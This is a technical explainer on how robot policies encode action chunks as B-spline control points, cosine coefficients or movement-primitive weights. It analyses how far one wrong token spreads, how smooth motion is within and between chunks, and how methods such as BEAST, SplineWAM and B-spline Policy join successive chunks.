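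The port is also limited evidence about BEAST itself. Guo and colleagues, who did not develop BEAST, wrote the port and placed it in a model that generates continuous values by flow matching, whereas BEAST-F predicts discrete tokens in parallel. Zhou and colleagues' own flow-matching test also found little or no difference between control points and raw actions. All the SplineWAM figures come from single training runs. On ordinary LIBERO, the port scored 94.8% and plain chunks 96.3%, and Guo and colleagues consider gaps of this size smaller than the variation between runs.

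### BEST: adaptive knots as tokens

BEST uses adaptive knots with discrete tokens. According to Luka-He's model card, it chooses the knots by mixed-integer linear programming, an optimization method in which some variables must be whole numbers, here presumably those that indicate whether each candidate knot is kept. The optimization adds knots where the path curves sharply and keeps the largest error within a tolerance, 0.01 by default.

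BEST also forces a knot wherever the gripper opens or closes and represents the gripper command with a spline of degree 0, so the command can change at the recorded moment. BEAST can also use a degree-0 spline for the gripper, but its command can change only at evenly spaced times.

Knot times need their own tokens. For a seven-dimensional arm, BEST uses eight tokens per control point, one for each dimension and one for the time. A chunk of 50 steps with 50 control points takes 400 tokens, compared with 350 for per-step binning.

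The card's benchmark on 100 LIBERO samples shows no compression. Chunks of 5 to 35 steps all have as many control points as steps. At each length, the minimum, mean and maximum counts are identical, so the counts may include padding, but the card gives no other evidence of shorter sequences. Encoding a chunk took 0.1 seconds for five steps and 5.4 seconds for 35, and 7% of the 35-step chunks failed to encode. At that speed, encoding 100,000 35-step chunks one at a time would take about six days.

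The card reports no policy trained on these tokens and cites only the BEAST paper, so there is no evidence yet that BEST helps a robot.

### The price of movable knots

Predicting knot times makes the output larger. *SplineWAM* predicts 36 pairs of a knot time and a seven-dimensional control point, or 288 numbers, while the plain chunk of 32 actions has 224. The spline uses fewer numbers than the raw actions only when its window is long enough to offset the added knot times. In aryankakad's cup-stacking model, 112 numbers cover an average of about 25 steps for six joints, or about 150 raw values. The compression is therefore about 1.3 times, although the number of steps per knot suggests 2.7 times.

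The network can also predict knots in the wrong order, which does not define a valid spline. When a knot comes before its predecessor, Han and colleagues move it to just after the predecessor, while Guo and colleagues move it to the same time as the predecessor, which can leave a jump in acceleration there. Both groups report that the network seldom predicts knots in the wrong order. Predicting the gaps between knots would guarantee the order, but an error in one gap would shift all later knots. Guo and colleagues found in preliminary tests that predicting absolute times worked better.

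SplineWAM uses one set of knots for all action dimensions, so the most complicated dimension determines how many knots the spline needs. When the gripper snaps shut, the extra knots apply to every joint, even those barely moving. Compression therefore tends to fall as a robot gains joints. Separate knots for each dimension would avoid this but would multiply the number of knot times to predict.

For a tokenizer, the more basic drawback is that position in the sequence no longer indicates time. BEAST's fifth control point always shapes the same part of the chunk. With adaptive knots, the fifth control point might affect the arm a tenth of a second or a full second from now, depending on the predicted knot times. An autoregressive decoder can predict those times first and then predict control points to match. A parallel decoder predicts both at once, so it could combine control points suited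 to a slow reach with knots suited to a quick grasp.

A variable duration also makes successive predictions harder to join, so SplineWAM needs a correction that compares decoded actions instead of spline parameters. Some designs avoid these problems by keeping the basis fixed. *OmniSAT* uses evenly spaced knots, and *SMILE* (2026), released a month after B-spline Policy, predicts control points for a fixed B-spline basis evaluated at uniform time steps.

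## How much of a trajectory one token changes

Zhou and colleagues write that each control point of a B-spline affects the curve only locally, and Han and colleagues list "local error isolation" among the properties that make B-splines suitable for fast manipulation. How long the error lasts matters because a policy that predicts dozens of tokens per chunk will get some of them wrong. The arm may recover from a wrong token that bends the path for a tenth of a second, but one that bends it for a whole second may leave the gripper in the wrong place.

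In the formula that turns control points into a path, one token affects only a local part of the path, though that part can be more than half the chunk. This locality does not hold for the encoding step, for positions when the actions are step-wise deltas, or for a policy that generates its tokens one after another.

### The reach of a control point

A clamped spline of degree P with N control points and evenly spaced knots has N − P knot spans. Each control point affects the curve only where its basis function is non-zero, which is on at most P + 1 spans. Control points near the ends affect fewer spans because the repeated knots there have no time between them. A cubic spline with ten control points has seven spans, and the control points affect 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of them, in order.

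On average, a control point affects a share (P + 1)/N of the spans. Exactly P + 1 basis functions are active on each of the N − P spans, so the number of spans each control point affects, summed over all N control points, is (P + 1)(N − P). Dividing this total by N control points and by N − P spans gives the average share.

| Degree | Control points | Spans | Largest share of the chunk | Average share |
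|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 57% | 40% |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 33% | 27% |
| 3 | 20 | 17 | 24% | 20% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 83% | 50% |
| 4 | 15 | 11 | 45% | 33% |

Zhou and colleagues used ten control points per chunk in their simulated tests. One control point could affect up to 57% of a chunk if the spline was cubic, or 83% if it had the released code's default degree of 4. The toy-kitchen policy built on BEAST-D also used ten control points, for 80 steps at 35 Hz, so one could affect up to 1.3 seconds of motion if the spline was cubic. The tabletop tasks on a real Franka arm used five control points, at least three of which affect the entire chunk.

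These shares overstate how much of the trajectory one token noticeably changes, because a basis function is close to zero near the edges of its support. An interior cubic basis function has 11/12 of its area in the middle two of its four spans. In the earlier example of a joint's turn, with 20 steps and ten control points, changing c₄ affects steps 3 to 14, but raising it by 0.1 moves only steps 6 to 11 by more than 0.02. The path moves by 0.065 at step 9, 0.007 at step 5 and 0.0015 at step 13.

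Even the single degree-4 polynomial with five control points retains some of this concentration. Its second control point has a weight of 42% a quarter of the way through the chunk and 5% three quarters of the way through, so an error in that point affects the whole chunk, but very unevenly.

Locality also helps when the robot replans early. If it executes only the first 8 of 20 steps, errors in the last four of the ten control points don't affect the executed motion, whereas an error in any cosine coefficient still does.

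Overlap also reduces the effect of small independent errors, which partly cancel because up to four control points determine the position at any moment. If each control point has a typical error of s, the typical error of the path away from the ends is about 0.7s. Locality matters most for occasional large errors, because small errors in every token make the whole path slightly wrong with any basis.

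### From a recorded action back to the control points

BEAST encodes an action chunk a by ridge regression, which gives the control points c = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀa. With a cubic spline, a change in one recorded action alters at most four entries of Φᵀa, but multiplying by the inverse matrix then spreads the change to all the control points.

The spread dies out quickly. ΦᵀΦ is a band matrix, with non-zero entries only near the diagonal, because two cubic basis functions overlap only if they are at most three places apart. The inverse of a band matrix generally has no zeros, but *Decay rates for inverses of band matrices* (Demko, Moss and Smith, 1984) gives a new proof that its entries decay exponentially away from the diagonal.

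The rate for cubic splines can be worked out. When there are many samples per span, each row of ΦᵀΦ away from the ends is proportional to

1, 120, 1191, 2416, 1191, 120, 1

The polynomial with these numbers as coefficients has −0.535 as its largest root (in absolute value) inside the unit circle, and this root sets the decay rate. The influence of a changed action therefore shrinks to about 54% and switches sign from one control point to the next.

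Suppose a recording has a twitch of 0.1 at a single step, at the centre of one basis function and far from either end. With the knot spacing of the 20-step example, the nearest control point rises by 0.080. The control points on either side of it each fall by 0.033, the next pair rise by 0.016, and the pair after that fall by 0.009. Token values are 0.0078 apart, so these control points move by roughly 10, 4, 2 and 1 token values, and the twitch changes at least seven tokens. The fitted path rises by only 0.042 at the step itself because the spline smooths away the rest.

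de Boor (1976) proved a related result for interpolation, in which the curve passes through every data point at the knots. For a cubic spline, the effect of one data point on the second derivative decays exponentially, at a rate with a bound that holds for any knot spacing. That doesn't quite carry over to the adaptive fits of Han and colleagues, because their procedure also chooses the knots. A twitch larger than the fitting tolerance can add knots, and a window with a fixed number of knots then covers less time.

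Encoding happens only when preparing training data, so it does not weaken error isolation on a running robot. But one noisy reading in that data changes the training targets for control points well away from it, whereas with per-step binning it changes only one token. With FAST, it generally changes every coefficient for that action dimension, although rounding removes many of these changes.

### When the actions are changes in position

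When control points describe absolute positions, changing one alters the path only where its basis function is nonzero. With step-wise deltas, the commands also change only in that interval, but the arm stays offset afterward because each position is the sum of all the deltas so far.

The total shift per unit change in a control point is the sum of its basis function's values over the steps, which is close to the number of steps the function covers divided by P + 1. In the 20-step example, an interior basis function covers 80/7 steps, so its values add up to about 20/7, or 2.9. Raising its control point by d leaves the arm about 2.9d from its intended position at the end of the chunk. If a command of 1 moves the hand by one centimetre per step, an error of 0.2 in c₄ displaces the hand by almost 6 millimetres by step 14, and the displacement remains for the rest of the chunk.

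Among the main benchmarks for BEAST, CALVIN and LIBERO control the hand by deltas, while the ALOHA tasks use absolute joint positions, according to Zhou and colleagues. Changing one control point on ALOHA therefore affects only a nearby stretch of the arm's actual path. On CALVIN and LIBERO, it changes only nearby commands, but because deltas accumulate, the rest of the path can shift too.

With cosines, by contrast, an error in any coefficient except the constant term's displaces the hand only temporarily, because the other cosines each sum to zero over the chunk. In a 20-step chunk, an error of δ in the coefficient of the slowest of these, which spans half a wave, displaces the hand by 2.0δ at the midpoint and by nothing at the end. An error of δ in the constant term, which sets the average, leaves a lasting shift of √20 δ, or about 4.5δ.

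With step-wise deltas, errors in most of the supposedly global cosine coefficients cause no lasting displacement, while an error in any of the supposedly local control points does. However, the cosine errors cancel only if the robot executes the whole chunk. If it replans after ten steps, the full 2.0δ displacement remains. In either case, the next chunk starts from new camera images, so the policy has a chance to correct the displacement.

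### Cosine coefficients and merged tokens

For absolute actions, changing a DCT coefficient by δ moves every step of its dimension, except any where the cosine is zero. In a chunk of H steps, no step moves by more than √(2/H) δ, which is 0.32δ for 20 steps. Changing an interior B-spline control point by δ moves the path by up to 0.65δ, but over far fewer steps.

The comparison also depends on how finely each method rounds. With FAST's usual multiplier of 10, a coefficient that is off by one can move any of the 20 steps by up to 0.032. A BEAST token that is off by one moves the interior of the path by at most about 0.005. But FAST's coefficients have far fewer plausible values, so a model is presumably less likely to make an off-by-one error with FAST.

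With byte-pair encoding, one token can change even more of the trajectory. A merged token can set coefficients for several action dimensions, and if it contains the wrong number of coefficients, it shifts all the later ones. In the earlier two-joint example, one extra zero after the 8 would give the first joint's sweep to the second joint, which should have held still.

A learned linear basis can mix action dimensions without merging. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction Error*, compared the DCT with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in the training data. A DCT coefficient belongs to one action dimension, but a PCA coefficient generally changes several at once. When they reduced each token to four possible values, PCA reconstructed the actions less accurately than the DCT at every number of tokens they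 tried. They suggest that PCA spreads coarse rounding errors across several physical coordinates.

### Weights of movement primitives

A ProMP weight multiplies a Gaussian bump, which never quite reaches zero, so in principle the weight affects the whole movement. In practice, its reach depends on the bump's width. A bump whose standard deviation equals the distance between neighbouring centres stays above 1% of its peak for about six such distances. A cubic B-spline basis function has a standard deviation of 0.58 knot spans, and a Gaussian bump that narrow stays above 1% for only 3.5 spans. If the bumps are narrow, choosing between ProMP weights and B-spline control points therefore makes little difference to locality.

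A DMP weight controls a force on the spring, so it has almost no effect before its bump becomes active, and the displacement it causes continues after the force ends. After a brief push, the displacement follows t e^(−at), where a = α/2τ as in the ProDMP solution. With α = 25 and τ = 1 second, it peaks after 0.08 seconds and takes about 0.6 seconds to fall to 1% of the peak. The phase variable scales the force down as the movement proceeds, so an error in a late weight tends to change the trajectory less than one in an early weight.

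Changing the goal affects more of the trajectory than changing any other DMP parameter. The resulting shift in the path grows over time, reaching 90% of its full size after 0.31 seconds with the same settings. In a one-second chunk, a wrong goal therefore displaces most of the motion, and the error never fades.

### Movable knots

With adaptive knots, a cubic control point still affects at most four spans, but the spans vary in length. It affects up to four steps if the knots are one step apart and up to 40 if they are ten apart. The fitting procedure places knots densely around intricate motion, so an error in one control point affects the fewest steps during delicate phases such as grasping, where it would do the most harm. During a long movement through free space, an error affects many more steps but usually matters less.

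An error in a knot time has a wider effect. Each span of a cubic curve depends on six knots, three on each side, so moving one knot changes up to six spans. *SplineWAM* uses the same knots for all action dimensions, so one wrong knot time affects every joint at once. The error also changes the timing of the arm's motion rather than its path. In BEST, which turns adaptive splines into tokens, one token in eight is a knot time, and an error in any of these tokens could have this effect.

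The last four of the 36 control points in a SplineWAM window have no effect on the path, because their basis functions begin at or after the end of the usable curve. Guo and colleagues keep them so that every row has the same layout, and still train the model to predict them. An interpretation that weighted all 36 equally would include four that the robot never uses.

The following table compares the effect of changing one parameter by δ in each representation, for a chunk of 20 steps at 20 Hz. Unless stated otherwise, the B-spline and ProMP rows use ten basis functions, and the changed parameter is the weight of an interior one.

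| Parameter | Steps it changes | Action dimensions | Final shift if actions are step-wise deltas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step bin | 1 | 1 | δ |
| Cubic control point, even knots | 11 or 12, mainly 6 | 1 | 2.9δ |
| Control point, degree 4, five in total | all, unevenly | 1 | about 4δ |
| Cubic control point, adaptive knots | up to four spans of varying length | 1 | a quarter of its reach in steps, times δ |
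| Adaptive knot time, cubic | up to six spans | all, if they share knots | depends on the motion |
| Lowest DCT coefficient | all, equally | 1 | 4.5δ |
| Any other DCT coefficient | nearly all | 1 | none |
| BPE token | nearly all | often several | depends on its coefficients |
| ProMP weight | all in principle, about 8 to 14 above 1% of the peak | 1 | 2.2δ |
| DMP weight | from its bump onwards, fading over about 12 steps | 1 | not applicable, since it describes positions |
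| DMP goal | all, increasingly | 1 | not applicable, since it describes positions |

With per-step bins, changing one token affects the fewest commands, but these bins require the most tokens. *ActionCodec2* tries to keep changes local by using learned tokens that encode one step at a time.

### How a policy spreads an error

The table shows how changing a parameter affects the decoded trajectory. A policy can also spread an error to other tokens before decoding, and how far it spreads depends on how the policy generates tokens.

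BEAST-F and BEAST-D predict all their tokens in one pass, with bidirectional attention between the placeholders, so the calculation for each control point draws on the calculations for all the others. However, the value selected for one token is not an input to the prediction of any other, so one bad selection cannot cause another. If the model confuses one cup with another, every control point is likely to be wrong, and a local basis does not confine the error to part of the trajectory.

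With autoregressive decoding, a wrong token becomes part of the input for all later tokens. For a seven-dimensional arm with ten control points, an error in the first BEAST token can influence the 69 that follow, including those for other joints and for the end of the chunk. Depending on what the model learned, it might correct the error in later tokens or continue the mistaken movement.

*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, June 2026) shows how far a few FAST tokens can redirect a policy. Chan and Kao replaced some of the action tokens of the FAST version of π0 while it controlled a Franka arm. They converted a direction, such as left or forward, into joint velocities and encoded those with FAST. Then they inserted part of the resulting token string into the policy's output and let the policy generate the rest.

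In the first test, four blocks surrounded a bowl, and the instruction did not specify which block to pick up. Chan and Kao inserted the first 1, 2, 4 or 6 tokens of a movement towards one of the blocks. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance to the block divided by the distance the hand travelled.

| Tokens inserted | Picked the intended block | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
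| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

The policy's complete strings had 8 to 36 tokens, including two that mark the end. Inserting two tokens was enough to determine which block the arm picked up. Inserting more made the path less direct, and the arm sometimes overshot the block. The percentages are consistent with 16 trials per setting, which would make the difference between 94% and 100% a single trial.

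In a second test, Chan and Kao inserted two tokens each time, but at later positions in the string. The arm then picked the intended block less often, although it still put a block in the bowl about as reliably as before. They conclude that low-frequency tokens determine the overall direction and high-frequency tokens only refine the movement.

The test does not clearly separate low frequencies from high ones. If the velocity is constant throughout the chunk, as the method seems to intend, all its coefficients above the lowest frequency are zero. The arm has eight action dimensions, and FAST lists the lowest frequency of every dimension first, so the first eight coefficients contain the entire steering command. The later tokens may have set the average velocity of other joints or encoded only zeros. Starting the steering later also lets the policy choose the first tokens itself, and by then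 it may have committed to another block.

In two further tests, the policy adapted to the inserted tokens. Across 80 trials in 20 scenes, its uncertainty was unusually low for the token immediately after the inserted ones, then rose again, so the insertion had not locked it into one continuation. In the other test, the policy initially picked the wrong object for two of the instructions. Inserting tokens that moved the robot towards the right object raised success on both from 0% to 100%, though the inserted tokens made up less than a quarter of the total.

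These experiments measure the combined effect of the decoder and the policy. Because the policy regenerates the remaining tokens, the change in the robot's path doesn't show how much of the trajectory the inserted tokens alone affect. To separate the two effects, one could decode each edited string twice, once with the original remaining tokens and once with the regenerated ones.

B-spline tokens would probably be less convenient for this kind of steering. The first seven BEAST tokens for a seven-dimensional arm set only the start of the chunk in each dimension. Holding a constant velocity throughout would take all 70 tokens, unless an autoregressive policy continued the movement from the first few. With FAST, one coefficient per joint is enough because each coefficient affects the whole chunk, which is also why an accidental error in one is damaging.

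### Tests that perturb tokens or parameters

Yang and colleagues tested the decoder alone by shifting one token at a time and measuring how much the decoded actions changed. They encoded each chunk of 16 seven-dimensional actions as 14 tokens, each with 256 possible values. They measured the change as the square root of the summed squared differences over all 112 numbers in the chunk. Shifting a token by four values changed the chunk by 0.034 per value with both the DCT and PCA, and by 0.043 per value with a small neural autoencoder. The autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the three but was the most sensitive to a wrong token.

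The measure captures the size of a change but not where it occurs. The DCT and PCA received nearly the same score, although a DCT token changes one action dimension and a PCA token can change all seven. Yang and colleagues did not test splines, and they left out byte-pair encoding, so their result does not cover complete FAST tokens.

For an evenly spaced B-spline, the columns of Φ give the decoder's response directly, so no experiment is needed. In the 20-step example, moving an interior control point by one token changes the chunk by about 0.009 on the same kind of measure. This figure is not directly comparable with those above, because the two methods scale and round their parameters differently.

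Learned tokenizers have no such formula. Chen and colleagues show that when a policy predicts the wrong tokens for a demonstrated action, the resulting error can be arbitrarily large compared with the tokenizer's reconstruction error. Ordinary training does not limit this error. Their remedy includes training the tokenizer to recover the right actions from deliberately corrupted tokens. With a B-spline, an error in one control point moves the path by at most the size of that error, or at most two thirds of it for an interior control point of a cubic spline.

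No published experiment appears to change individual BEAST tokens on a running policy, though one may exist. The closest test on spline parameters comes from *SplineWAM*, where the robot keeps moving while the model computes the next window, so the start of the new curve must match actions the robot has already committed to. *SplineWAM* tests two ways of enforcing this match. One pulls the leading rows of knots and control points towards those of the previous window. The other compares the decoded actions and adjusts whichever parameters affect them.

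With a simulated delay of eight steps, Guo and colleagues measured 39.4% success on LIBERO-Plus when they matched rows and 47.5% when they matched actions. On RoboCasa, the rates were 63.8% and 65.7%, respectively. Matching rows assumes that each row controls only the action with the same index, which they note is false for every cubic B-spline. But the rows of successive windows can also cover different stretches of time, so the test does not isolate the effect of overlapping basis functions. All the figures come from single training runs.

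The derivation also shows how few parameters a local correction can use. If all eight steps fall within one long knot span, only four control points per action dimension affect them. For a seven-dimensional arm, 28 control-point values must then adjust 56 action values. Moving one step of the path therefore moves its neighbours too, and no choice of control points can produce an arbitrary change at every step.

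### What a single control point reveals

A BEAST token's position in the string shows which action dimension it can affect and over which part of the chunk. The decoder computes each action as a weighted sum of coefficients, so each token's contribution can be calculated exactly. At step 8 of the earlier example, only c₂ to c₅ contribute, and c₃ and c₄ together account for 91% of the weight. Raising the token for c₄ by 10 would raise the action at that step by 0.05. Someone investigating why a joint moved too far at step 8 therefore needs to check only four of the 70 tokens, and in practice only two or three.

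An action can also be broken down into contributions from cosine coefficients, but this is less useful because each coefficient affects the whole trajectory. The action at step 8 is an exact weighted sum of all 20 coefficients for its dimension, though many are zero after rounding. FAST's merged tokens must be unpacked into coefficients before this sum can be calculated. For B-splines with adaptive knots, the weights can be calculated only after reading the knot times.

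For smooth motion, a control point's value is close to the joint's position at the corresponding time, but around a sharp peak it can lie well beyond the path. The value also does not reliably reflect a single moment in the demonstrations, because the encoding spreads each recorded action over several control points. With step-wise deltas, even a correct control point does not give the arm's position, which depends on all earlier commands.

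*SplineWAM* represents the gripper command as a smooth curve and converts it to open or closed by checking which side of the midpoint it is on. A small change to a gripper token moves a control point of this curve, which may make no difference to the command or may shift the moment of closing by a step or more. To tell which, one has to decode the curve and see where it crosses the midpoint, because the weights alone are not enough.

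The breakdown can show that c₄ moved the joint too far, but not why the policy predicted that value. The cause could be an error in interpreting the image or instruction or, with autoregressive decoding, an earlier token for a different joint.

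## Smoothness within chunks and where chunks meet

A robot's motion can be rough even when the policy predicts every token correctly, because the decoded path may wobble within a chunk or jump where one chunk ends and the next begins. Splines have no automatic advantage over FAST's cosines within a chunk, where Zhou and colleagues claim that BEAST produces smooth curves. Between chunks, BEAST guarantees that the path is continuous but not that its velocity is, although they claim "mathematically guaranteed smooth transitions."

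### Inside a chunk

A cubic spline has continuous velocity and acceleration, but its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, can jump at every knot. A sum of cosines has continuous derivatives of every order. So does a spline of degree 4 with five control points, because it has no knots inside the chunk. Shirai and colleagues used this setting when they tested BEAST on LIBERO.

A movement with continuous derivatives can still be rough. For example, the fastest cosine in a 20-step chunk reverses direction at every step, so a large coefficient on it would shake the arm. How rough the movement can be depends on how much fast variation the representation keeps. Ten cubic control points over 20 steps cannot follow a tremor that alternates from step to step, but 20 control points can follow much of it. FAST starts with all 20 frequencies and uses rounding to remove the weak ones.

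Rounding in BEAST can push neighbouring control points in opposite directions, which adds a slow wiggle. With ten cubic control points over 20 steps, the worst such pattern changes the acceleration by about 0.002 per step squared, except near the ends of the chunk. Per-step binning can change it by 0.016, because its rounding errors can change sign at every step instead of after almost three.

In FAST, rounding usually makes the path smoother, but it can amplify a ripple. With the usual multiplier of 10, a coefficient of 0.06 rounds up to 0.1. At the highest frequency, a coefficient of 0.1 moves the commands near the middle of a 20-step chunk alternately up and down by 0.03.

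Some jitter in the training data survives FAST's rounding. *Z-sight* (2026) applies FAST to human hand positions estimated from video, which jitter by millimetres from frame to frame. Smoothing the positions first shortened the token sequences by 13% on one dataset and 21% on another, so FAST had been using tokens to encode the jitter. A spline with few control points would have removed much of it before rounding.

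Neither representation suits a gripper that closes abruptly. A cubic spline with few control points blurs the change and adds ripples, while FAST keeps it sharp only if the policy predicts several high-frequency coefficients correctly. In the earlier eight-step example of a jump from −1 to 1, if the policy predicts 0 instead of −6 for the third non-zero coefficient, the command before the jump varies between −1.31 and −0.75 instead of staying near −1.

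Such ripples are harmless if the robot only checks whether the gripper command is above or below the midpoint, as in *SplineWAM*, but they matter for a gripper that follows the commanded opening continuously.

### What a pinned control point guarantees

Pinning c₀, the first control point of the new chunk, to the last action of the old one makes the two curves meet. The slope at the start also depends on the second control point:

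y′(0) = (P/Δ)(c₁ − c₀)

where Δ is the length of a knot span. Only the first two basis functions have a slope at the start of the curve. The first falls at a rate of P/Δ, and the second rises at the same rate. By symmetry, the slope at the end of the old chunk is P/Δ times the difference between its last two control points.

BEAST leaves c₁ to the policy, so the slope at the start of a new chunk may not match the slope at the end of the old one. Suppose a joint moves at a steady 0.05 per step, encoded with ten cubic control points per 20 steps. The last two control points of the old chunk are 0.048 apart. If the policy predicts c₁ equal to c₀ in the new chunk, an error of about six token values, the path is still continuous but the joint's velocity drops to zero where the chunks meet.

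Pinning the second control point as well would fix the slope. If the robot executes the whole old chunk and both chunks have the same knot spacing, the rule is

c₁ = c₀ + (last control point of the old chunk − its second-to-last)

If the robot switches to a new chunk partway through the old one, the program can instead set c₁ from the old curve's slope at that moment, as B-spline movement primitives do. For a cubic with evenly spaced knots, setting a third control point would also match the acceleration.

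Pinning affects the commands less than the continuous curve, because the first basis function fades within two steps at these settings. Suppose the old chunk leaves a joint at rest at 0, and the policy places every control point of the new chunk at d. The table gives the first five commands after the seam, as multiples of d.

| Pinned control points | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
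| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| c₀ | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| c₀ and c₁ | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

With only c₀ pinned, the joint still has to cover 73% of the gap in a single step. Pinning both reduces the largest step to 33% of the gap. Reading the same curve five times as often would also help, since the first command would then cover 20% of the gap even with only c₀ pinned.

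Stronger constraints make the robot slower to react to changes. If someone has just moved the object, the new chunk should depart from the old one, but pinning two control points delays that departure by a few steps.

### What the guarantee means for delta actions

The pinned value c₀ is an action, so its physical meaning depends on the action space. With absolute actions, pinning makes the commanded position continuous. With step-wise deltas, the action is roughly a velocity, so pinning makes the velocity continuous, but the acceleration can still jump. The guarantee is stronger for step-wise deltas, but it matters less there because each new command starts from the arm's current position, so switching chunks cannot make the commanded position jump by more than one delta.

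Chunk-wise deltas measure displacement from the robot's state at the start of the chunk, so each new chunk should start near zero, or more precisely at the difference between the last commanded position and the new reference state. Copying the last action from the old chunk would be a mistake. If that chunk ended five centimetres from its starting point, the copied value would command the hand to move another five centimetres at once.

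Policies in CALVIN and LIBERO control the hand by deltas, so BEAST's main simulated results provide little evidence about whether pinning prevents jumps in position. The real Franka arms and the two-armed ALOHA robot used joint positions, but Zhou and colleagues did not compare policies with and without pinning on these robots.

### FAST at the seam

FAST does not constrain where a chunk starts. The first action is a weighted sum of all the coefficients, so no single token sets it, and rounded coefficients would rarely sum to exactly the required value. Yang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *ABPolicy*, also observe that the DCT makes motion smoother within chunks but leaves the discontinuities between them.

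The cosines also cause their own problem where chunks meet, because they are all flat half a step before the first action and half a step after the last. A sum of only a few cosines therefore flattens at both ends of the chunk, even if the joint was moving steadily. This suits a joint that starts and ends at rest, like the one in the earlier example, but not one in the middle of a long reach.

Suppose a joint moves from −0.975 to 0.975 at a constant 0.05 per step, over two chunks of 20 steps. With a multiplier of 10, FAST represents each chunk with three non-zero integers. In the decoded motion, the last three steps before the seam shrink to 0.044, 0.032 and 0.017. The joint then moves 0.103 in the step between chunks and 0.017 in the next. It slows to about a third of the demonstrated speed, jumps to about twice the demonstrated speed at the seam, and slows to a third again, although the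 tokens encode the demonstration as accurately as the multiplier allows.

A cubic spline can represent a straight line exactly, so BEAST has only rounding error here. Each step stays between 0.042 and 0.058, even without a pinned control point. FAST could reduce the stutter with a larger multiplier, but would then need more tokens. Executing only the first part of each chunk would avoid the flattening at the end but not at the start. Step-wise deltas remove the problem for this motion, because a constant speed becomes a constant action, which needs only the lowest-frequency coefficient.

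### BEAST's toy test

Zhou and colleagues support their smoothness claim with the same toy task in which BEAST had a lower average error than binning. They generated 2,000 one-second trajectories at 100 Hz, trained a small autoregressive transformer for 8,000 steps to predict them from three given points, and tested it on 200 more trajectories.

Each model then predicted three chunks in a row. In the plotted examples, the binned chunks were jerky where they met, while the BEAST curves were smooth and joined without a gap. The error figures do not measure smoothness, because a path can be jerky and still stay close to its target.

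The task also favours BEAST in two ways. First, the target curves are cubic splines, which a B-spline basis fits well by construction. Second, BEAST used only five tokens for 100 steps, so the first basis function fades slowly and pinning spreads a correction over many commands. The joint would cover only 4 to 6% of a gap in the first step, depending on the degree, compared with 73% for ten cubic control points over 20 steps. FAST was not tested, so the results show an advantage over binning but cannot show whether BEAST has one over cosines.

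### Choosing where to enter the new curve

Temporal ensembling, an older way to smooth transitions between chunks, averages overlapping predictions for the same moment. Zhou and colleagues object that it requires a new prediction at nearly every step, which limits how fast the robot can work. Averaging two valid movements may also produce an invalid one.

B-spline Policy instead changes the point at which the robot enters the new curve. While the network computes a prediction, the robot keeps moving along the old curve, so the start of the new one is out of date when it arrives. Han and colleagues search the new curve for the point closest to the last executed action:

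t* = the t that minimizes the mean squared difference between S_new(t) and a_last

The robot then continues from t*. This procedure is called segment alignment. In the real-world tests, the search for t* covered the first half of the predicted segment.

Alignment changes the timing of the predicted curve but not its shape. If the new curve passes two centimetres to the side of the hand, the closest point is still two centimetres away. Alignment also compares only positions. A back-and-forth wipe passes through the same positions on both strokes, so the search could pick a point on the stroke going the wrong way.

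Han and colleagues tested alignment on Speed Stacking, the two-armed cup task. Aligned segments gave higher success rates and a more consistent speed-up, and the benefit grew with speed. Without alignment, success depended heavily on how fast the robot moved. They explain that a jump between segments puts the robot in a situation unlike its training data, and the policy then spends time recovering or fails.

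They did not use alignment in simulation with delta actions because it has no clear physical meaning there. Matching deltas would mean that the hand has the same velocity at two moments, not that it is in the same place.

### Matching actions instead of parameters

*SplineWAM* builds on real-time chunking (RTC), a 2025 method by Black, Galliker and Levine for policies that generate a chunk by gradually refining noise. During refinement, RTC pulls the beginning of the new chunk towards the actions the robot has already committed to, and the rest of the chunk adapts to them.

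RTC cannot be applied directly to the knots and control points of an adaptive spline. If a joint moves at 0.05 per step, neighbouring control points differ by 0.05 when knots are one step apart and by 0.25 when they are five steps apart. Both sets of control points describe the same motion, so pulling one set towards the other would distort a path that already matched.

Guo and colleagues therefore compare decoded actions, in a method they call Jacobian-pullback real-time chunking (JP-RTC). At each refinement step, it does the following:

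1. Estimate the finished spline from its current noisy version.
2. Decode the steps that overlap the committed actions, and subtract them from those actions to get the residual r.
3. Compute the Jacobian J, a matrix showing how much each decoded action would change with a small change in each knot time or control point.
4. Find the parameter change that best removes the difference, and steer the refinement in that direction.

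The parameter change is

δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹r

where λ penalizes large changes. The penalty is needed because many parameter changes can have nearly the same effect on a few actions. With the scaling that Guo and colleagues use, the correction mostly moves control points and leaves knot times alone, so it bends the start of the curve without changing its timing much. For an ordinary chunk, J simply selects the first rows, and the method reduces to RTC.

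JP-RTC does not guarantee exact agreement, because the penalty and the limited number of refinement steps can leave a small difference. On the real robot, Guo and colleagues smooth the seam afterwards.

The tests used two-armed robots at 30 Hz, with ten scene configurations per task and three trials per configuration. Arrange Bookshelf requires placing three books, Charge Earphone requires two plug insertions, and Clean Whiteboard is mostly wiping. The table gives success rates in percent, with the average share of scored stages completed in brackets.

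| Task | Plain chunks with RTC | Spline, parameters matched | Spline, actions matched (JP-RTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange Bookshelf | 20.0 (52.2) | 10.0 (35.6) | 23.3 (54.4) |
| Charge Earphone | 26.7 (73.3) | 13.3 (43.3) | 26.7 (57.5) |
| Clean Whiteboard | 50.0 (67.5) | 46.7 (68.3) | 60.0 (74.2) |

The two spline columns come from the same trained model, so their difference reflects only how the seam is handled. Over all 90 trials, matching actions succeeded 33 times and matching parameters 21 times. A gap of that size could just barely be due to chance, but matching actions did better in every task and in both simulated benchmarks. Plain chunks succeeded 29 times, which is too close to 33 to show that splines are better.

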